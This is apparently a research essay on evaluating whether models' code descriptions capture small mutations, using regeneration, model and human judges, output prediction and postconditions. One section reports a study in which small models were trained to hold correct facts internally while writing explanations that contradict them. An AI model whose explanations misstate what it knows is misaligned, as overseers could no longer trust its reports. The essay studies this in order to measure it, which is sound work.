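Correcting for noise requires a, the chance that the regenerated code shows the change when the description states it, and b, the chance that the code shows the change when the description doesn't. Researchers can estimate both on the mutants they are testing. To estimate a, a person writes a description that states the change, such as "returns True if the balance is exactly zero after any operation", and the researchers count how often code regenerated from it shows the change. To estimate b, they give the regenerator a correct description of the original program and count how often its code still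 behaves like the mutant.

This accounts for bias, because a regenerator that keeps reverting to the familiar program will do so in the controls too. It requires a lot of careful writing and adds some random error, since a and b are now estimates. In the earlier example with 150 mutants, estimating each rate from another 150 programs would raise the standard error of s from 0.13 to about 0.16 with the noisy regenerator, and from 0.05 to 0.06 with the reliable one.

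The controls are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real descriptions. A plain sentence written by a person is easier to follow than a model's paragraph that calls the change a bug, so using it as a control may make the estimate of a too high. An accurate description of the original code leaves little room for a lucky guess, so it may make the estimate of b too low. It would probably be better to create both controls by editing the models' own descriptions, adding or correcting only the words about the change to estimate a, and removing only those words to estimate b.

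### Names, inputs and labels

Giving the regenerator a neutral function name removes one cause of bias. Min and colleagues used `func` and Denny and colleagues used `foo`, and either would stop the regenerator from seeing "below zero" in the header. A neutral name should also make a memorised solution harder to recall. The describer should still see the real name, because a developer's assistant would, and misleading names make code harder to describe. The researchers then have to remove the name from the description as well. But a description that relies on the name, such as "does what its name suggests", will then fail.

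Testing only on distinguishing inputs prevents false failures from unrelated mistakes, such as returning the wrong result for an empty list. But `below_zero` returns only True or False, so any program that returns an answer on a distinguishing input will match either the original or the mutant. For example, a program that always returns False would match the mutant on 1, 2, −4, 5. The tests therefore need at least one distinguishing input where the mutant returns True and one where it returns False.

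With several such inputs, researchers can give each regenerated program one of three labels: original behaviour, mutant behaviour or neither. A program that crashes or contains `balance <= 0` is labelled "neither", which is weak evidence about the description. Leaving these programs out can reduce the noise. Suppose the noisy regenerator produces neither behaviour 30% of the time, regardless of the description. Among the remaining programs, a rises from 0.50 to 0.71 and b from 0.20 to 0.29, which widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.43. The standard error of s falls from 0.13 to 0.11, even though there are fewer results. But if clear descriptions lead to "neither" less often than vague ones, leaving those programs out will bias the estimate, so researchers should report how many there were.

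ProbeGen, the search tool from Allamanis and Yin, can also group regenerated programs by behaviour. It starts with all the programs in one group, picks two from the largest group and looks for an input on which they behave differently. It then runs every program on that input and splits the groups by the results. The groups would show whether the "neither" programs share one misreading or have unrelated faults. For mutants, the setting that treats all error messages as the same would need changing, because otherwise a program that crashed because of a typing mistake would match a mutant that crashes for a different reason.

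### More attempts and more regenerators

Generating several programs from each description takes only computing time, but it reduces only random variation. Using regenerators from different developers can also reduce bias, unless they all share the same bias. They may well share some, because they have probably all trained on the standard solutions to HumanEval. Allamanis and colleagues avoided mixing models because one model may misread another's descriptions. Researchers can measure how often such misreadings happen by running controls for each regenerator, but each additional model needs its own values of a and b.

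Researchers could also tell the regenerator to reproduce the behaviour in the description even if the description calls it a mistake. This should prevent some unwanted corrections, though researchers would have to use the controls to check whether the instruction works.

### Applying a described change

Researchers could also use the edit task from Allamanis and colleagues, with the original as the old version and the mutant as the new one. The regenerator then rewrites one line instead of a whole function, so it has fewer chances to make an unrelated mistake. It is also unlikely to change `<` to `==` unless the description mentions it, which keeps b low.

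In the original experiment, the exact-match rule also made *a* low. Gemini Pro produced the exact edit only 19.4% of the time even when it worked from the human reviewer's comment, partly because some comments were about something other than the edit. With mutants, researchers can run the edited program and label its behaviour.

The drawback of showing the describer both versions is that the task becomes much easier. When `balance < 0` appears next to `balance == 0`, it is obvious which condition to describe. A high score would show that a model can summarise a pull request, where both versions are available, but not that it would identify the unusual condition when explaining one version alone.

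A compromise would be to show the describer only the mutant, then give the regenerator the original code and ask it to edit whatever conflicts with the description. If the description leaves out the change, the regenerator should leave the original unchanged, and the test will correctly record a miss. But starting from the original may make the regenerator more likely to dismiss "exactly zero" as loose wording.

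### Human judgement

People can compare the descriptions of the original and the mutant, as the raters did for Khatib and colleagues, or check a single description against the code. How much raters agree depends heavily on their instructions. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had nine people rate 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three ratings per summary. For how well the content matched the code, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. It was only about 0.2 in an older dataset with 226 raters.

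Even with clear criteria, a larger group often doesn't agree completely. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people read 24 explanations of why a program had failed a test and judged whether each one identified the problem. All 12 agreed on only 10 of the explanations.

Whether a description states one particular change is a narrower question, and the two raters in the mutation study almost always agreed on it. Their main source of error was probably knowing there was a change to find. Mixing in unchanged programs and hiding which model wrote each description would reduce this error but add work, and Crupi and colleagues already needed 3,489 ratings.

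### A model as judge

A model can do a human rater's job much faster. It gets the code and the description, or two descriptions, and answers the same question the rater would. Khatib and colleagues think this might work for their task because the answer is yes or no, and they suggest first testing the model's answers against their human labels.

Studies often find high agreement between model judges and people. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reviews earlier studies. In one, model and human scores had correlations of 0.59 to 0.84. In another, GPT-4o agreed with people 94.6% of the time on whether a summary was trivial, but only 72% of the time on whether it was sufficient. Judging whether a description leaves out a change is more like judging whether a summary is sufficient.

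Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo was the best judge they tried. It agreed moderately with people about summaries, but accepted half of the incorrect programs when deciding whether code matched a written specification. The models they tested are now old, but newer judges can also seem more accurate than they are.

Porbeck and colleagues compared three newer models with their 12 human raters. On whether an explanation identified the problem, the models agreed with individual people 86% of the time on average. But people passed 91% of the explanations and the models passed about 92%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree about 85% of the time. On whether an explanation suggested a useful next step, Grok-4.1-fast passed every explanation, so its 90.3% agreement is the share that people passed. Such figures barely measure whether a judge can recognise a bad description, so researchers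 should report its errors separately for descriptions that state the change and those that don't.

A model judge can also make the same mistakes as the describer. If the describer says that a function returns the smallest item because it is named `get_min`, the judge may accept the description for the same reason. Khatib and colleagues cite a study in which models appeared to favour summaries they had written themselves. A judge from a different developer would avoid that bias, but it might still share the describer's familiarity with standard algorithms.

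### Scores and later repairs

Porbeck and colleagues found better evidence for model judges by using explanations of bugs to fix them. They translated 12 real Java bugs into Python and had each model explain the failures using different combinations of information, such as the code, the failing test and the error message. Each explanation got one point for each of six criteria it met. They used simple rules to check whether it was readable and whether it referred to specific code, and the model judged the other four criteria. The model then tried to fix the bug with the explanation in its prompt, and a fix passed if the failing test now succeeded.

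The table shows the results for explanations based mainly on three kinds of information.

| Model | Fixed with no explanation | Fixed with lowest-scoring quarter | Fixed with highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |

The scores clearly have some relation to how useful an explanation is, and a bad explanation can apparently be worse than none. This is consistent with the scores' weak agreement with human raters, because the raters saw only explanations that gpt-5-mini wrote with all the information available. Most of those explanations were good, while the repair experiment included many poor ones.

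The relation may be weaker than it appears in the table. Some bugs are easier both to explain and to fix, which would produce the same pattern even if the explanations made no difference. There were only 12 bugs, so the roughly 500 attempts in each quarter are far from independent. The same model also wrote the explanation, judged it and made the repair. An explanation can help someone fix a bug without mentioning every condition in the code, so a high score doesn't mean the description includes a small change to the code.

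### Choosing between two programs

Researchers can show a judge, either a person or a model, the original program and the mutant in random order and ask which one the description fits, rather than whether the description is good. The judge should also be allowed to answer that it fits both equally. This separates descriptions that are too vague to distinguish the programs from wrong ones that fit the mutant better. For example, "the account runs out of money" fits both programs, while "the balance falls below zero" fits only the original.

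Without the third option, a judge has to guess when the description is vague. If a share s of descriptions state the change and the rest are vague, a perfect judge will be right with probability s + (1 − s)/2, so 80% correct answers would mean only 60% of the descriptions state the change. False descriptions make s harder to estimate, because they lead the judge to the wrong program every time.

The closest evidence comes from Li and Shin's test, in which GPT-4 usually detected when a single program didn't match a human-written description. Showing the judge both programs should make the task easier because the difference between them shows where to look, but a slight hint in the description's wording may then be enough to identify the right one. For example, "this function contains a bug" would point to the mutant without describing what changed. Replacing the original with a second mutant,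 such as one with `balance <= 0`, would remove that clue.

### Predicting outputs

Researchers can also give a reader only the description and a distinguishing input, and ask for the output. For the operations 1, −1, a reader of "exactly zero" should answer True, and a reader of "below zero" should answer False. Nobody has to write a program, and the researchers can get the correct answer by running the mutant.

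A model can still make a mistake working out the answer, especially for a complex function, as Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues found when models predicted outputs from code. Short inputs that need little arithmetic should reduce this risk.

Guessing is also a problem when there are only two possible outputs. With four distinguishing inputs, a reader who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. As in the choice between programs, "the description doesn't say" should be an allowed answer. The hand-written control is useful here too, since wrong answers on it are probably the reader's mistakes.

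### Turning the description into conditions

A model can also translate the description into a postcondition, a statement about a function's inputs and output that must be true whenever the function finishes. The mutant of `below_zero` should satisfy this one:

```python
from itertools import accumulate
assert result == (0 in accumulate(operations))
```

Here `accumulate` produces the balance after each operation. Researchers run the original and the mutant on the distinguishing inputs and check which one satisfies the condition.

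| Programs that satisfy the condition | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the mutant | The description states the change |
| Only the original | The description gives the original behaviour |
| Both | The description or the translation left the change out |
| Neither | The description or the translation is wrong |

Checking conditions has an advantage over regeneration because a condition can cover only part of a function's behaviour. A weak condition, such as one that requires the result to be True or False, accepts both programs and so doesn't distinguish between them. A regenerated program always does something, even in cases the description doesn't cover.

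Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested this translation on the human-written text of the 164 HumanEval problems. They called the task nl2postcond. They counted a condition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every EvalPlus test. They also collected wrong programs written by GPT-3.5, a median of 55 per problem, and measured how many of them each correct condition rejected.

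GPT-4 wrote correct conditions 63% of the time when given only the text. The correct ones rejected 85% of the wrong programs on average, and 35.1% of the conditions rejected all of them. When GPT-4 was prompted for a simpler condition covering one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, and at least one of ten attempts was correct for 158 of the 164 problems. But the simpler conditions rejected only 52% of the wrong programs.

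Some kinds of condition rejected far more wrong programs than others. In a sample of 900 simpler conditions, 47% included a check on the type of the result, and such checks rejected only 27% of the wrong programs. Checks that a number equals a particular expression rejected 89%, but only 17.5% of the sample included one. A condition usually needs this second kind of check to detect a changed comparator, and it may then be almost a new version of the function, with the same risk of coding errors.

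Code from real projects is harder. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) used 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects, with an average of about 24 mutants each. A set of conditions had to accept the correct code and reject every mutant to count as complete.

| Model and source | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from the human-written comment | 43.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5, from the code | 49.3% | 29.0% |
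| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the comment | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the code | 64.5% | 23.4% |

Some of the failures with comments must be due to what the comments leave out, but the models often failed when given the code too. Rejecting 24 mutants is also harder than rejecting one. When Zhang and Zhai kept only a random tenth of the mutants (two or three per function), GPT-5's completeness across all the settings rose from 25.5% to 33.1%, or about two thirds of its correct sets.

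In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 54% failed because the model misused the notation for writing conditions. A short guide to the notation raised Claude's share of correct sets from 63% to 81%. Another 34% of the sample failed because the model added an unsupported requirement. For example, one comment said that a function removes repeated and trailing underscores, but Claude's condition also ruled out leading ones, which would cause a false failure in a test of descriptions.

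Checking that a condition accepts the correct code is not enough. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a condition that is always true gets a perfect score for correctness, so the paper also tests conditions on altered outputs. For a mutant, researchers already have an altered output, namely the original program's output on an input where the two programs differ.

Tests can also make conditions look stronger than they are. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) used a software verifier, which tries to prove that a condition holds for all allowed inputs. Only 2.8–4.8% of conditions written with the nl2postcond prompt let the verifier detect every mutant, compared with 12.9–29.9% when models also wrote conditions saying which inputs were allowed. Researchers who already have distinguishing inputs don't need such a proof, but they need to keep invalid inputs out of the tests.

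### When the measurement is right and the words are wrong

An automatic measure can find the right information even when the explanation is wrong. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to write an explanation of some code, followed by tags for facts such as the code's running time. They also trained a simple classifier to predict these facts from the model's internal activity over the explanation, and its predictions were correct 98.6% of the time.

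The explanations were fluent but described other algorithms. For a function that sorts a list, one model gave the correct tags but wrote that the code "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a follow-up experiment, where the classifier was right every time, the explanations gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

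Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code, so the wrong explanations are not surprising. The models were also about the size of GPT-2, so the result doesn't show how often current models do this. It does show that a model can be trained to have the right information in its internal activity but not in the text it writes. A regenerator that starts afresh avoids this problem because it is given only the text, but it can still get the right answer from a guess or a convention that a person wouldn't share. With any method, someone has to read a sample of the descriptions.

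### Comparing the methods on the same mutants

Applying regeneration, a model judge and human judgement to the same descriptions could directly test the objection to regeneration. Khatib and colleagues have released a suitable sample of 300 descriptions, one by GPT-4 and one by GPT-5.2 for each of 150 mutants of 50 LBPP programs. Their rater found the change in 202 of the descriptions.

Two new raters would see the original code, the mutant and one description, without knowing which model wrote the description. They would choose one of three labels: it states the change, it describes the original behaviour, or it fits both versions. Saying only that there is a bug would not count as stating the change. A third person would settle disagreements. A model judge from another developer would also label the descriptions under the same rules.

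Two models would each write five programs from every description, with a neutral function name and no access to the original code. A description would pass if more than half of its ten programs matched the mutant on all the distinguishing inputs. The controls would be 50 of the original programs and 150 hand-written descriptions that state the change. In total, the two models would write 5,000 short programs.

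The researchers should decide in advance what would count as a good result. If the new labels are split roughly like the old ones, these thresholds seem reasonable:

| Result | Descriptions that state the change, among passes | Descriptions that state the change, among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Against the objection: a is at least 0.9 and b at most 0.1 | 95% or more | 19% or less |
| For the objection: a is at most 0.7 and b at least 0.3 | 83% or less | 47% or more |

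With 202 descriptions that state the change and 98 that don't, an a of 0.9 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a b of 0.1 about 6. The true margins would be somewhat wider, because six descriptions come from each program. If the result fell between the two thresholds, regeneration might be good enough to rank models but not to judge a single description. If a differed much between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even the ranking would be doubtful.

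The controls would help explain a bad result. If the regenerators also failed with the hand-written descriptions, the problem would be the regenerators themselves. If they failed only with the models' descriptions, the cause might be confusing wording, comments about bugs or raters who were too generous. The model judge's error rates on the same 300 descriptions would show whether using a judge would be an improvement on regeneration.

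Most of the operator changes that Khatib and colleagues show are drastic, so the experiment should also include about 100 new mutants that differ from the original only at a boundary, such as `<` changed to `<=`. The researchers should report results for these mutants separately, because regeneration could do well on the first 150 mutants and still fail on the boundary ones.
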